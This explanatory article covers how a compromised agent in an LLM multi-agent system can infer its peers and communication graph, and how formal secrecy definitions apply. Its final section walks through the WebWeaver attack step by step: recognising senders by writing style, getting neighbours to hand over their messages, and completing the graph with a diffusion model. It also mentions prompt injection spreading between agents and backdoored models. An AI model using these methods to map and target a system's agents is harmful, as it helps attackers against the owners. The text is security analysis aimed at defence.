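# Hiding the structure of a multi-agent AI system from a compromised agent

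## Multi-agent systems, compromised agents and what there is to hide

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages to do a shared or negotiated task. An attacker who takes control of one agent gets that agent's data and powers. From inside the system, the attacker may also be able to work out which other agents exist, what each one does and which of them talk to one another. Hiding the structure of the system means limiting what the attacker can work out while still letting the agents do their job.

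Owners want to hide the arrangement of agents partly because it is a design that a competitor could copy. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, treat it as intellectual property. Another reason is that an attacker who knows the arrangement can choose which agents to attack. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) mentions, as possible targets, agents that receive messages from many others or sit on many of the routes between them. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes an attack that uses an inferred graph of the agents to determine its path through the system.

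Cryptographers have long studied a version of this problem for ordinary computer networks, but research on it for AI agents is recent. In *WebWeaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that maps a multi-agent system from one compromised agent. They found only one earlier attack close enough for a direct comparison.

### Agents, messages and orchestrators

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program built around an LLM that can also act, for example by searching the web, querying a database, keeping notes between steps or sending a payment. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines LLM agents as language models with added tools, memory or autonomy. In a multi-agent system, agents can also write to each other. When an agent receives a message,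 its program adds the text to the model's input, the model writes a reply, and the program sends it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system more fully as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either directly or by changing a shared environment. It adds that modern agents often communicate in free-form text, whereas older distributed systems used rigid formats. This matters for secrecy because free text can contain names, habits of phrasing and stray remarks about other agents.

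The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one way for agents to exchange messages and work. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). One agent, the client, sends a message to another, the server. The server either answers at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and passes through states such as "working" and "completed". The client tracks the task by checking repeatedly, holding a connection open, or giving the server an address to send updates to. The server returns the task's output, such as a document, as an "artifact".

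Many systems also have an orchestrator, which decides which agent works next and on what. The orchestrator is often an agent itself. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which several copies of the company's coding agent work as a team. One copy leads the team, assigning tasks and combining the results, and its teammates can also write to each other directly. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* contrasts these teammates with the same product's "subagents", which report to a single parent and cannot talk to each other.

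### The system as a graph

Such a pattern is usually drawn as a communication graph, with a node for each agent and an edge for each link between two agents that exchange messages. Many papers call this graph the topology. An agent's peers are all the other agents in the system, and its neighbours are the peers it has a direct link to.

Four shapes come up again and again. For six agents, A to F, they look like this:

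| Shape | Links | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F | 5 |
| Star | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, A–F | 5 |
| Tree | A–B, A–C, B–D, B–E, C–F | 5 |
| Complete graph | every agent with every other | 15 |

(Chains and stars are also trees in the mathematical sense, but papers on agents mostly use "tree" to mean a branching hierarchy.) The shape determines much of what one agent sees. The agent at the centre of a star is linked to every other agent, while an agent at the edge sees only one neighbour.

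For calculation, the same information goes into an adjacency matrix **A**, a square table with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if there is a link from agent *i* to agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Cheung and colleagues use a directed graph without loops, in which a 1 means that agent *j* can receive messages from agent *i*. Xiong and colleagues use a graph in which every link runs both ways, so the matrix is symmetric. Both papers assume that no agent is isolated.

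### How an attacker comes to control an agent

When several organisations share a system, one of them may own the hostile agent. Xiong and colleagues imagine universities that each bring an agent to joint research, where one university uses its place in the project to map another's system. An attacker can also plant instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a retrieved document or a message from another agent. Ko and colleagues point to experiments in which injected instructions copied themselves from agent to agent. Finally, the owner may have downloaded the agent's model from an open repository where somebody had tampered with it to add a hidden backdoor.

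Many of the scenarios in Ko and colleagues' position paper are plausible attacks that nobody has yet recorded in a shared system of this kind. How the attacker got in makes little difference to the question of structure, because in every case the attacker sees what the agent sees and controls what it does while the agent goes on taking part.

### A purchasing system with six agents

Suppose a company buys its supplies through six agents. The Planner splits each purchase into steps. The Researcher looks for suppliers, the Negotiator bargains with them, Legal checks the terms, Payment sends the money and the Auditor checks the payments afterwards. They have six links:

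```
Researcher --- Planner --- Negotiator
                   \         /
                    \       /
                      Legal --- Payment --- Auditor
```

All links run both ways, so the adjacency matrix is symmetric:

| | Planner | Researcher | Negotiator | Legal | Payment | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
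| Legal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Auditor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker controls the Negotiator. To bargain with a supplier, the Negotiator needs:

- the item, the quantity, the deadline and the highest acceptable price, which come from the Planner;
- a way to send draft terms to Legal and get an answer;
- a way to check that these messages come from somebody entitled to give it orders;
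- a channel to the supplier.

It can do all of this without knowing that a Researcher found the supplier, that the Planner and Legal also talk to each other directly, or that an Auditor exists. It has no use for the name of the agent that pays, or for the models and machines on which its peers run. It could even do without the names "Planner" and "Legal", so long as it could tell an order from an approval. (Some things it can guess from the job alone. A company that buys things must pay for them somehow.)

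Six agents form 15 pairs. If the Negotiator knows that there are six agents, its own row of the matrix covers five pairs, which leaves ten to hide. Each of those ten may or may not have a link, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible graphs, of which 828 connect all six agents into one network. Xiong and colleagues represent what the attacker knows with a second matrix **M**, which has a 1 wherever the attacker has observed whether a link exists and a 0 elsewhere. Mapping the system then means filling in the entries of **A** where **M** is 0. If the Negotiator does not know how many peers it has, it also does not know the size of **A**.

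### Four layers of structure

The graph is only part of what an owner may want to hide. The structure of a system has four layers:

- the attributes of the peers: each one's role, instructions, tools, underlying model and owner;
- the agent's own links, meaning which peers it exchanges messages with;
- the links among the others, such as the one between Legal and Payment;
- the details of deployment: how many agents there are, on which hosts they run, and which registries list them.

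An attacker can know one layer of the structure without knowing the next. Xiong and colleagues assume an attacker who already has a list of the participating agents and lacks only the links between them. Similarly, the Negotiator might learn that there is a Payment agent without learning who instructs it. An agent's own links are the hardest layer to hide from it, since it has to send its messages somewhere, but a designer can still hide who is at the other end.

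Keeping the content of messages secret is a separate problem from hiding the structure. If Legal and Payment encrypt their exchange, neither the Negotiator nor anybody on the network can read the contract in it. But someone watching the network can still see that two machines exchanged data, when, in which direction and how much. This metadata is part of the structure. Encryption also doesn't protect against the Negotiator on its own links, because the Negotiator is the intended reader of what arrives there. The two problems overlap when the content of a message reveals structure, as when a message from Legal mentions "our auditor".

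### What current systems show by default

Builders of agent frameworks have mostly wanted agents to find and understand each other, so they chose defaults that support this. Microsoft documents a "group chat" pattern for its Agent Framework, a software library for building multi-agent systems. An orchestrator picks the next speaker, and all agents see the full conversation history. In Microsoft's sample code, each participant has a name like "Writer" and a one-line description of what it does. When such a name appears beside a message, it reveals the sender's role.

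Messages in this group chat travel along a star with the orchestrator in the middle, as Tehsin notes in a blog post, but each participant reads as much as it would in a complete graph. If the purchasing system ran this way, the Negotiator would read what Legal writes to Payment and every question from the Auditor, so the carefully designed graph above would give no protection.

Anthropic's agent teams also seem to let members see who else is on the team. Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a vendor's guide, reports that a configuration file lists every member's name, identifier and type, and that teammates can read it to find one another. This is a sensible default when one person owns all the agents and none of them is hostile.

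A2A makes the opposite assumption, that the agents may have no prior relationship. Its designers treat the remote agent as opaque, and Ghumare explains that a client gets no access to its tools, memory, model or internal plan. The client instead gets an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes the agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every server to make one available. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page lists a name, a description, the supported interfaces, a version and the agent's skills as required fields. The specification's sample card, for a fictional route planner, contains three network addresses on one host, the company behind the agent, the sign-in method and two skills with example requests.

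By default, such a card sits at a fixed, well-known path on the agent's domain. Ghumare stresses that the card is public even though the agent's working address requires authentication, since a new client could not discover an agent whose card it had no permission to fetch. Of the four layers, a card reveals part of the agent's attributes and part of the deployment, but the standard fields contain nothing about the agent's links to others. If Payment publishes a card, the Negotiator can learn Payment's role and host without messaging it, as long as the Negotiator can make web requests and knows or guesses the domain.

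Owners can publish less about their agents. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists the addresses of internal agents and the descriptions of sensitive skills as details that may need protection. It suggests access controls on the card, and registries (searchable directories of cards) that return a short card to the public and a longer one to an authenticated partner. An agent may also keep an extended card that only authenticated callers receive. These measures work well against outsiders but poorly against the Negotiator, which has valid credentials and will pass the check. To keep Payment's card from the Negotiator, the owner has to limit each agent's access to the cards of the agents it works with. A2A does not specify how a registry should do this because it has no standard registry, as Ghumare points out in the second part of his guide.

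One rule in the same guide does apply to an insider. When a caller asks about a task it has no right to see, the server should answer exactly as if the task did not exist. If the answers differed, a caller could count the existing tasks by trying one identifier after another.

### Four places to look from

Everything that a compromised agent receives, computes and observes during a run makes up its view. Attackers elsewhere see other things:

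| Vantage point | In the example | Sees directly | Must infer or obtain some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | the compromised Negotiator | its own instructions and tools, its messages with the Planner and Legal, whatever the framework shares with all members | agents it has no link to, and the links among its peers |
| Outside user | an employee who requests a purchase | the request and the final answer | everything in between |
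| Network observer | someone who records the company's traffic | which machines exchange data, when and how much | roles, and the content of encrypted messages |
| Registry | the operator of a directory of Agent Cards | the cards, and which clients look up which agents | the messages that follow a lookup |

Some papers describe attackers who fit more than one row. Cheung and colleagues describe an outsider who submits queries and reads final outputs, but they assume this outsider has also obtained the messages between agents through a leak. The attacker in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* has no such access, but may word queries so that the final answer reveals what individual agents wrote. Success rates from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable. A real attacker can also combine positions. For example, the Negotiator may query a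 registry like any other client, and if it shares a machine with a peer, it may be able to watch some of that peer's traffic.

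## What it means for structure to stay secret

Whether the rest of the purchasing system stays secret depends on what an attacker could conclude from the Negotiator's view. Logicians and cryptographers have defined secrecy in different ways, and the same system can meet one definition but not another.

### What an agent cannot rule out

Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, start from a simple idea: one agent keeps a secret from another if the other can never rule out any possibility for it. They describe a system as the set of all its possible runs. A point *p* is one moment in one run, and K_i(*p*) is the set of points at which agent *i* would have exactly the same information as at *p*. Agent *j* keeps total secrecy from agent *i* if, for every two points *p* and *q*,

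K_i(*p*) ∩ K_j(*q*) ≠ ∅

This means that every state *i* can be in is compatible with every state *j* can be in.

Halpern and O'Neill concede that this is too strong for almost any real system. The Planner's state includes the order it has just sent, so the Negotiator can rule out every state in which the Planner sent a different one. They therefore let the designer protect only part of a state and list what the other agent may rule out. They also let any function of the whole system's state replace the agent *j*, and the communication graph can be that function. For the purchasing system, the definition then lets the Negotiator rule out graphs that contradict its own links, but requires every other graph to remain possible.

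They recommend proving secrecy on the assumption that agents forget nothing. This is the right assumption for a compromised agent, because an attacker can copy each message elsewhere even if the agent's program discards it.

### Counting the possible graphs

The Negotiator starts with the 1,024 possible graphs from the earlier count, which differ only in the ten pairs it cannot see. If it also learns that exactly four of those pairs are linked, 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 graphs remain possible. In 161 of these, all six agents are connected, directly or through other agents.

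An attacker may also have a prior belief about how people build such systems. Suppose the Negotiator assumes the system has one of the four common shapes: chain, star, tree or complete graph. The Negotiator has two neighbours. It would have five in a complete graph and either one or five in a star, so it can rule out both. This leaves 50 trees, of which 24 are chains.

All 50 are wrong, because the Planner, the Negotiator and Legal form a ring, and a tree has no rings. The Negotiator could discover the mistake if it learned that there are four links besides its own two, because a tree on six agents has only five links in total.

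In this example, beliefs about the agents' jobs narrow down the structure more. Suppose the Negotiator correctly guesses that the Researcher deals only with the Planner and the Auditor only with Payment. That leaves three pairs in doubt: Planner–Legal, Planner–Payment and Legal–Payment. If the Negotiator also knows that four links remain, including the two it has guessed, then two of these three pairs must be linked, which leaves three possible graphs.

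| What the Negotiator knows or assumes, besides its own links | Graphs left |
|---|---|
| there are six agents | 1,024 |
| all six belong to one network | 828 |
| four links remain | 210 |
| four links remain, and all six belong to one network | 161 |
| the system is a tree (wrong in this case) | 50 |
| the Researcher deals only with the Planner, the Auditor only with Payment, and four links remain | 3 |

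The guesses about jobs did not come from any message, so no protocol could have prevented them. A fair test of a protocol has to compare what the attacker believes after the run with what it believed before.

### When a possibility is not enough

A compromised agent that cannot rule out any graph may still be able to guess the right one almost every time. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, Bob types a word and the system shows it to Alice. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray makes her see a random word instead. She can never rule out any word, so Bob's word is secret by the definition above, even though the word she sees is almost always the one he typed.

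The same can happen to the graph. A faulty log might show the Negotiator the true graph 99% of the time and otherwise one of the 1,024 possible graphs at random. If all the graphs were equally likely beforehand, seeing one raises its probability from about 0.1% to 99%.

Their probabilistic definition closes this gap. The other agent's probability for each possibility must be the same whatever it observes. Applied to the Negotiator, this gives, for every graph *G*,

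Pr(*G* | view) = Pr(*G* | own links)

An attacker who had narrowed the graph down to three possibilities before the run may still have those three afterwards, but the run must not make any of them more likely.

A designer rarely knows what the attacker initially believed. For such cases, Halpern and O'Neill borrow the concept of evidence from statistics. The Negotiator obtains no evidence about the graph if each thing it could observe is equally likely under every graph that fits the Negotiator's own links. This condition requires no prior, and the cryptographic definitions below use a similar comparison.

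### Agents that should not know of each other

The definitions so far treat the number of agents as known. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) also covers hiding the existence of agents. It studies problems in which each agent controls some variables, such as the time of a meeting, and the agents must find values that satisfy the constraints between them. Two agents are neighbours if they share a constraint.

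Agent privacy means that no agent can discover the identity, or even the existence, of an agent that is not its neighbour. For example, suppose a chief executive has to schedule one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a second company. A journalist who learned that the other executive was involved might guess that the companies plan to merge.

In the purchasing system, agent privacy would keep the Negotiator from learning that the Researcher, Payment and the Auditor exist. The group chat described earlier breaks agent privacy as soon as one of them speaks. Xiong and colleagues assume an attacker who starts with a list of the participants, so there is no agent privacy even before the attack begins. Where agent privacy does hold, the attacker doesn't know how many agents the graph contains. The number of possible graphs consistent with the Negotiator's own links would be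 64 with five agents, 32,768 with seven, and more than two million with eight.

Topology privacy means that no agent may discover a node, an edge or a cycle in the graph unless one of its own variables is part of it. The Negotiator must not learn how many other neighbours the Planner has. It may learn that it is on a cycle that runs through the Planner and Legal, but not how long the cycle is or whether the Planner and Legal talk directly or through another agent.

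Some facts leak under any protocol. If two neighbours must choose different colours and only two colours exist, each can work out the other's colour from its own. Léauté and Faltings use the term semi-private information for private facts that an agent can infer from its initial knowledge and its own part of the solution, and they don't require a protocol to protect them. Similarly, when a supplier tells the Negotiator that the money has arrived, the Negotiator learns that something in the company can make payments, but not whether a separate Payment agent or Legal made this one.

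Léauté and Faltings assume that every agent follows the protocol, that agents do not pool what they learn, and that each agent initially knows of no other agents except its neighbours. A system with a public directory of agents violates the last assumption, so their guarantees would not apply to it unchanged.

### Telling two graphs apart

Cryptographers usually define secrecy through a game that an attacker should be unable to win. Moran, Orlov and Richelson (2015), in *Topology-Hiding Computation*, wrote one for graphs:

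1. The attacker chooses which agents to corrupt, what inputs they use, and two graphs, G0 and G1. The corrupted agents must have the same neighbourhood in both.
2. A referee picks one of the graphs at random, without telling the attacker which, and runs the protocol on it.
3. The attacker receives everything the corrupted agents saw and guesses which graph it was.

A coin toss wins half the time. The protocol is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better:

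|Pr(win) − 1/2| ≤ μ(*n*)

Here *n* is a security parameter, such as the length of the encryption keys, and μ is a negligible function, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than every power of 1/*n*. The limit on computing power matters because Halpern and O'Neill's basic definitions assume an agent that draws every conclusion its information allows, including those that would require breaking encryption.

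To test the purchasing system, let G0 be the real graph and G1 be the same graph with the Auditor attached to Legal instead of Payment. The Negotiator has the same neighbours in both. Suppose the Auditor has to warn everyone of a fraud, using a simple broadcast that Moran and colleagues describe to show its weakness. In the first round, the Auditor sends a 1 to its neighbours and every other agent sends a 0. In each later round, agents that have received a 1 pass it on.

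In G0 the warning goes from the Auditor to Payment in round one, from Payment to Legal in round two, and from Legal to the Negotiator in round three. In G1 it reaches the Negotiator in round two. An attacker who counts the rounds wins every time, even though the warning is the same in both cases and no agent mentions the graph.

The leak also matters outside the game. If the Negotiator knows that there are six agents and that the warning came from the Auditor, a first 1 in round three, from Legal but not yet from the Planner, fits only 44 of the 1,024 graphs. This reveals both the Auditor's distance and its direction. *Topology-Hiding Communication from minimal assumptions* (Ball, Boyle and colleagues, 2023) treats direction and distance as separate properties to hide, and finds that whether a protocol is possible can depend on which of them it must hide.

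*From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) defines a similar game for an attacker who watches encrypted traffic between agents and names two workflows instead of two graphs. Dangol measures success by the advantage, |2 Pr(win) − 1|, which is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right, and requires it to be exactly 0.

### Faking the view

Moran and colleagues' other definition compares the real protocol with an imaginary one run by a perfectly trustworthy helper. The helper does nothing except tell each agent who its neighbours are, collect the inputs and return the outputs. In *Is Information-Theoretic Topology-Hiding Computation Possible?*, Ball, Boyle and colleagues say the goal is for the attacker to learn no more than the corrupted parties' neighbours, inputs and outputs.

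To prove that a protocol meets this standard, a cryptographer writes a program called a simulator. It receives only what the corrupted agent would get from the helper, and must produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. If it succeeds, the real view gives the attacker nothing useful beyond what the helper provides, because the attacker could have run the simulator instead.

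For the Negotiator, the simulator would know that the neighbours are the Planner and Legal and that the output was, say, a fraud warning. From this it would have to write out every message and its timing. With the simple broadcast it gets stuck immediately, since nothing tells it whether the first 1 should arrive in round two or round three. (Later protocols hide this timing by cryptographic means.)

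A protocol that passes the simulation test is also secure in Moran and colleagues' game if its output does not depend on the graph. The simulator is given the same neighbours and output in G0 and G1, so it produces views with the same distribution. Each real view is indistinguishable from its simulated version, so the two real views are indistinguishable from each other.

### Three hard cases

The output itself may depend on the graph. Akavia, LaVigne and Moran, in *Topology-Hiding Computation on All Graphs*, define topology hiding as revealing nothing about the graph beyond what the output reveals, which can be a lot. Ball and colleagues' slides list the average number of links per agent among the things such a protocol may compute. In the purchasing system the average is 2. If the Negotiator knows that there are six agents, it can work out that there are six links, subtract its own two,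 and narrow the possible graphs from 1,024 to 210. Under the simulation definition, this is not a leak. In the game, however, an attacker could choose two graphs with different averages and win. An owner who relies on a simulation proof therefore still needs to check how much the permitted output reveals about the graph.

Messages can also mention other agents. Suppose Legal replies to a draft contract with "our auditor wants a second quote". If the Negotiator didn't know about the Auditor, the remark breaks agent privacy. If the Negotiator already knew all six agents, the remark rules out none of the 1,024 graphs, because Legal may have heard about the quote from Payment. But the remark makes a link between Legal and the Auditor seem more likely, so it violates the probabilistic definition even though that link doesn't exist.

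Under the simulation definition, whether the protocol passes depends on what the designers said the Negotiator should receive. If they specified only "approved" or "rejected", the simulator cannot produce the remark, and the protocol fails. If they specified Legal's opinion in free text, the simulator gets the remark as part of the output, and the protocol passes despite the leak. This seems to me the weakest point of the cryptographic definitions for agents that write prose, since a designer can satisfy them by permitting too much. Léauté and Faltings address a simpler form of the problem, in which a message about one agent's variable passes through another agent, by replacing the names with codenames.

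Finally, two compromised agents can pool what they know. If the attacker controls the Auditor as well as the Negotiator, together they know whether each of nine of the fifteen pairs is linked. The other six pairs leave 64 possible graphs. With three compromised agents, three pairs are unknown, and with four, only one is. Moran and colleagues' definitions cover this case: they give the attacker the joint view of all corrupted agents and treat all their neighbourhoods as known. Halpern and O'Neill's framework can treat the two agents as a single agent with both sets of information. Léauté and Faltings's guarantees assume that compromised agents do not pool information.

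### Reading the scores in experiments

Most experiments on LLM agents do not prove anything of this kind. They run an attack and measure how much of the graph it recovers. Say that the Negotiator names five links among the ten hidden pairs, and three of them exist. Its precision, the share of its guesses that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the four real links that it found, is 3/4 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

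F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

That result is less impressive given the base rate, the share of pairs that have a link, which is 4/10 here. An attacker who knows nothing and claims that every pair has a link gets a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. Scores also rise if the researchers count links that the attacker knew from the start. Scoring all fifteen pairs includes the Negotiator's own two links, which raises the F1 of the Negotiator's guesses to 0.77.

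The base rate varies greatly with the system's shape. Blindly claiming every link gives a perfect F1 of 1 in a complete graph, 0.50 in a chain of six agents and 0.18 in a chain of twenty. Xiong and colleagues report scores by shape, so their results can be compared with this blind guess. CZRL, a graph-completion method they used as a baseline, reached an F1 of only 0.33 to 0.58 on complete graphs, where the blind guess scores 1. Their own attack scored 0.87 to 0.94 on chains, far above any blind guess. A few of these figures need care. For complete graphs on one set of mathematics problems, they report a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.96, but F1 cannot be higher than both precision and recall.

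Some attacks give each pair a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is then AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it easier to compare across shapes but can also make an attack look better than it is. For example, a chain of twenty agents has 19 links among 190 pairs, so an attack that catches 90% of the links and wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would be wrong about half the pairs it flags.

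Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) applies when the attacker ranks each agent's possible neighbours. An agent's score is 1 divided by the position of the first true neighbour on its list, so 1/2 if that neighbour comes second, and MRR is the average score over all agents. Random lists score surprisingly well. An agent with one neighbour among five candidates averages 0.46 from a random order, and in a complete graph every order scores 1. Xiong and colleagues take CZRL's MRR of 0.54 to 0.67 as a sign that it often ranks the right agent near the top, but random lists would average about 0.68 in six-agent systems spread evenly over their four shapes, and less in larger systems.

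A low attack score is weaker evidence of secrecy than a proof, because it describes only one attack. Xiong and colleagues tested a filter that rejects requests for the identities of neighbouring agents. It cut the score of the earlier attack, which asks for those identities, to almost zero. Their own attack, which recognises senders by how they write, still recovered most of the structure, so testing only the earlier attack would have made the structure look safe. Dangol likewise notes that an untuned traffic classifier can only understate the leak. An average score can also hide a leak of the one link that matters, for example if an attack identifies who pays but does poorly on everything else.

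A proof limits how often any attacker of the kind it covers can succeed, as long as the attacker sees nothing that the proof left out. Dangol gives the arithmetic for workflows, and it also applies to graphs. If there are *K* equally likely graphs and no attacker has an advantage above *a* in telling any two of them apart, no attacker can name the right graph with a probability above 1/*K* + *a*. With 1,024 graphs and an advantage of at most 0.01, the Negotiator would be right at most about 1.1% of the time. If it had already narrowed the graphs to three by thinking about what purchasing agents do, the limit from the same proof would be about 34%.

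## How one compromised agent can identify its peers and map the system

Agents with different jobs write differently, so a message can reveal its sender even without a name attached. WebWeaver, an attack that Xiong and colleagues published in March 2026, uses these differences to map a system from inside one ordinary agent.

The earlier attack used for comparison has stricter requirements. The attacker must take over the agent that starts the whole system and ask the other agents directly who they are. In a project shared by several organisations, an attacker is more likely to control an agent in the middle, such as the Negotiator.

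### What the attacker starts with

WebWeaver's attacker controls one agent, which can be anywhere in the system. The threat model allows the attacker to control up to half of the agents, but every experiment used one. The compromised agent keeps doing its job, reads the messages it receives, and can ask its neighbours for context. Xiong and colleagues consider these requests normal because agents on different machines sometimes lose their connection and need a message resent.

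The attacker also has the list of participating agents mentioned earlier. The attack needs this list, so it could not run as published in a system with agent privacy, where the attacker would not have it.

Finally, the attacker can run a similar system of its own and record which agent sent each message and which agents were linked. In the university example, one university records the agents in its own collaboration and uses what it learns on a system that another university runs in a different field. This is the most demanding of the assumptions, and much of the evidence below concerns how similar the two systems must be.

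If the purchasing company removes all names from its messages, the Negotiator can tell that two different peers write to it, but not which two. There are 10 ways to pick two neighbours from five peers and 1,024 ways to link those peers to each other, so 10,240 graphs are possible.

### Recognising who wrote a message

The attacker uses the recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Here the categories are the agents. For a message *m*, the classifier estimates

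P(sender = *s* | *m*)

for each agent *s* and names the agent with the highest value. It looks at the vocabulary and meaning of the text and at simple measures of style, such as the length of words, the amount of punctuation and the share of digits and capital letters. It also takes in some facts about the circumstances: the round in which the message arrived, which agent received it, and whether that agent seems to be a hub.

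To attack the purchasing system, an attacker would set up an imitation company with a planner, a researcher, a negotiator and other agents, give it made-up purchases, and record the traffic. The imitation Planner might write mostly about quantities and deadlines, and the imitation Legal about clauses and liability. The classifier learns these patterns. The real Negotiator then gives the classifier the messages it receives from its peers. If the classifier labels one peer "Planner" and the other "Legal", the number of possible graphs falls from 10,240 to 1,024.

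In a framework that labels each message with its sender's name, the Negotiator would already have this information. The classifier matters more when the attacker obtains messages that other agents received, with the senders' names removed.

### Finding the other links with the neighbours' help

In the active version of the attack, the compromised agent gets its neighbours to hand over messages they have received, and the request spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The classifier also labels the senders of these messages, so the attacker learns the neighbours' links as well as the compromised agent's own.

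If every label is right, the Negotiator's knowledge grows quickly:

| What the Negotiator has obtained | Graphs left |
|---|---|
| messages from two unnamed peers | 10,240 |
| the labels "Planner" and "Legal" for those peers | 1,024 |
| the messages that the Planner received | 64 |
| the messages that Legal received | 8 |
| the messages that the Researcher received | 2 |

The Planner's messages show that it hears from the Researcher and Legal but not from Payment or the Auditor. Legal's messages reveal its link with Payment. The Researcher hears only from the Planner, so the attacker only has to work out whether Payment and the Auditor are linked. WebWeaver assumes that no agent is isolated, and the Auditor has no other possible neighbour, so the two must be linked. The attacker can therefore map the whole graph without seeing any of Payment's messages.

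The table also shows two linked agents as unlinked if they exchange no messages while the attacker is observing. For example, an agent that sends messages only when a payment looks wrong could go undetected for weeks.

### Completing the graph without asking anyone

When the neighbours refuse, the attacker knows only its own links and has to guess the rest. WebWeaver does this with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Such a model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to examples. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce something that resembles the examples. Xiong and colleagues use adjacency matrices as the examples, so the result is a plausible graph.

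The difficulty is that a plausible graph may contradict what the attacker already knows. The Negotiator has this much of the matrix, with a question mark for each unknown entry:

| | Planner | Researcher | Negotiator | Legal | Payment | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Researcher | ? | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| Negotiator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
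| Payment | ? | ? | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| Auditor | ? | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 0 |

The mask **M**, introduced earlier, has a 1 for each known entry and a 0 for each question mark. After every cleaning step, the attacker combines two matrices:

**X**(*t*−1) = (1 − **M**) ⊙ **X**_pred + **M** ⊙ **X**_obs

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. **X**_pred is the model's slightly less noisy version of the whole matrix, and **X**_obs contains the known entries at that step's noise level. The first term vanishes where **M** is 1, leaving the known value, and the second vanishes where **M** is 0, leaving the model's prediction.

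The known entries need noise because the model has only ever seen matrices that are equally noisy throughout, and a few perfectly clean numbers would confuse it. The amount comes from

**X**_obs = √ᾱ · **A**_obs + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where **A**_obs holds the known links, ε is random noise, and ᾱ rises from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At a step where ᾱ is 0.64, the link between the Negotiator and Legal enters as 0.8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. At the last step ᾱ is 1, the noise disappears, and the entry is exactly 1. The model may have drifted towards a graph without this link at every stage along the way, but the mask put the link back each time. Entries above a cutoff then count as links and the others do not.

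Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that, with a perfectly trained model and enough steps, the completed graphs have the right probabilities given the known links. The proof seems to establish less than that, because it doesn't address the difference between the known links, which the theorem is about, and the known links with each step's noise added, which the model's guesses depend on. The method does preserve the known entries, but experiments are needed to determine how accurate its guesses are for the others.

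The mask also preserves mistakes. If the classifier has labelled Legal's messages as the Auditor's, the false link becomes a "known" entry and the model builds the rest of the graph around it.

According to the formulas, the completion step takes no text as input. It infers the links among the Negotiator's peers only from the Negotiator's own links and the graphs in the training set. If the attacker's imitation company had the same six links as the real one, the model could return the true graph. If the training set contained only chains, stars, trees and complete graphs with the agents in random places, the Negotiator's two links would lead the model to one of the 50 trees counted earlier, all of them wrong. A tree picked at random from the 50 contains, on average, one of the four hidden links, for an F1 of 0.29 on the hidden pairs. Counting the Negotiator's own two links raises this to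 0.55. The best of the 50 contains three of the four hidden links and lacks only the one between the Planner and Legal, which closes the ring.

### What the experiments found

Xiong and colleagues tested the attack with four sets of tasks and four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B. (The numbers are billions of parameters, the adjustable values in a model.) In each run, all agents used the same model and differed only in their role prompts, the standing instructions that give each agent its job. The systems had between 5 and 20 agents. The published scores are averages over the models and over several arrangements of agents:

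| Dataset | Content | F1 for senders | F1 for the graph, with the neighbours' messages | F1 for the graph, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | commonsense questions | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Fact | factual statements | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Bias | statements based on stereotypes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The classifier did worst on commonsense questions, where the agents' reasoning varied more. When the attack used the neighbours' messages, it never reported a false link on any dataset, but it missed almost a quarter of the real links on CSQA.

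For comparison with the scores in the last column, an attacker who claims that every pair of agents has a link would average an F1 of about 0.62 in six-agent systems spread evenly over the four common shapes, and 0.50 in ten-agent systems. The completion model therefore does better than a blind guess, but by much less than a score of 0.8 suggests. Some shapes are also easier to infer than others. An attacker at the edge of a star who recognises the shape immediately knows all the links, because its one neighbour must be the centre. An attacker at the end of a six-agent chain still faces 24 possible orders for the four agents beyond its neighbour.

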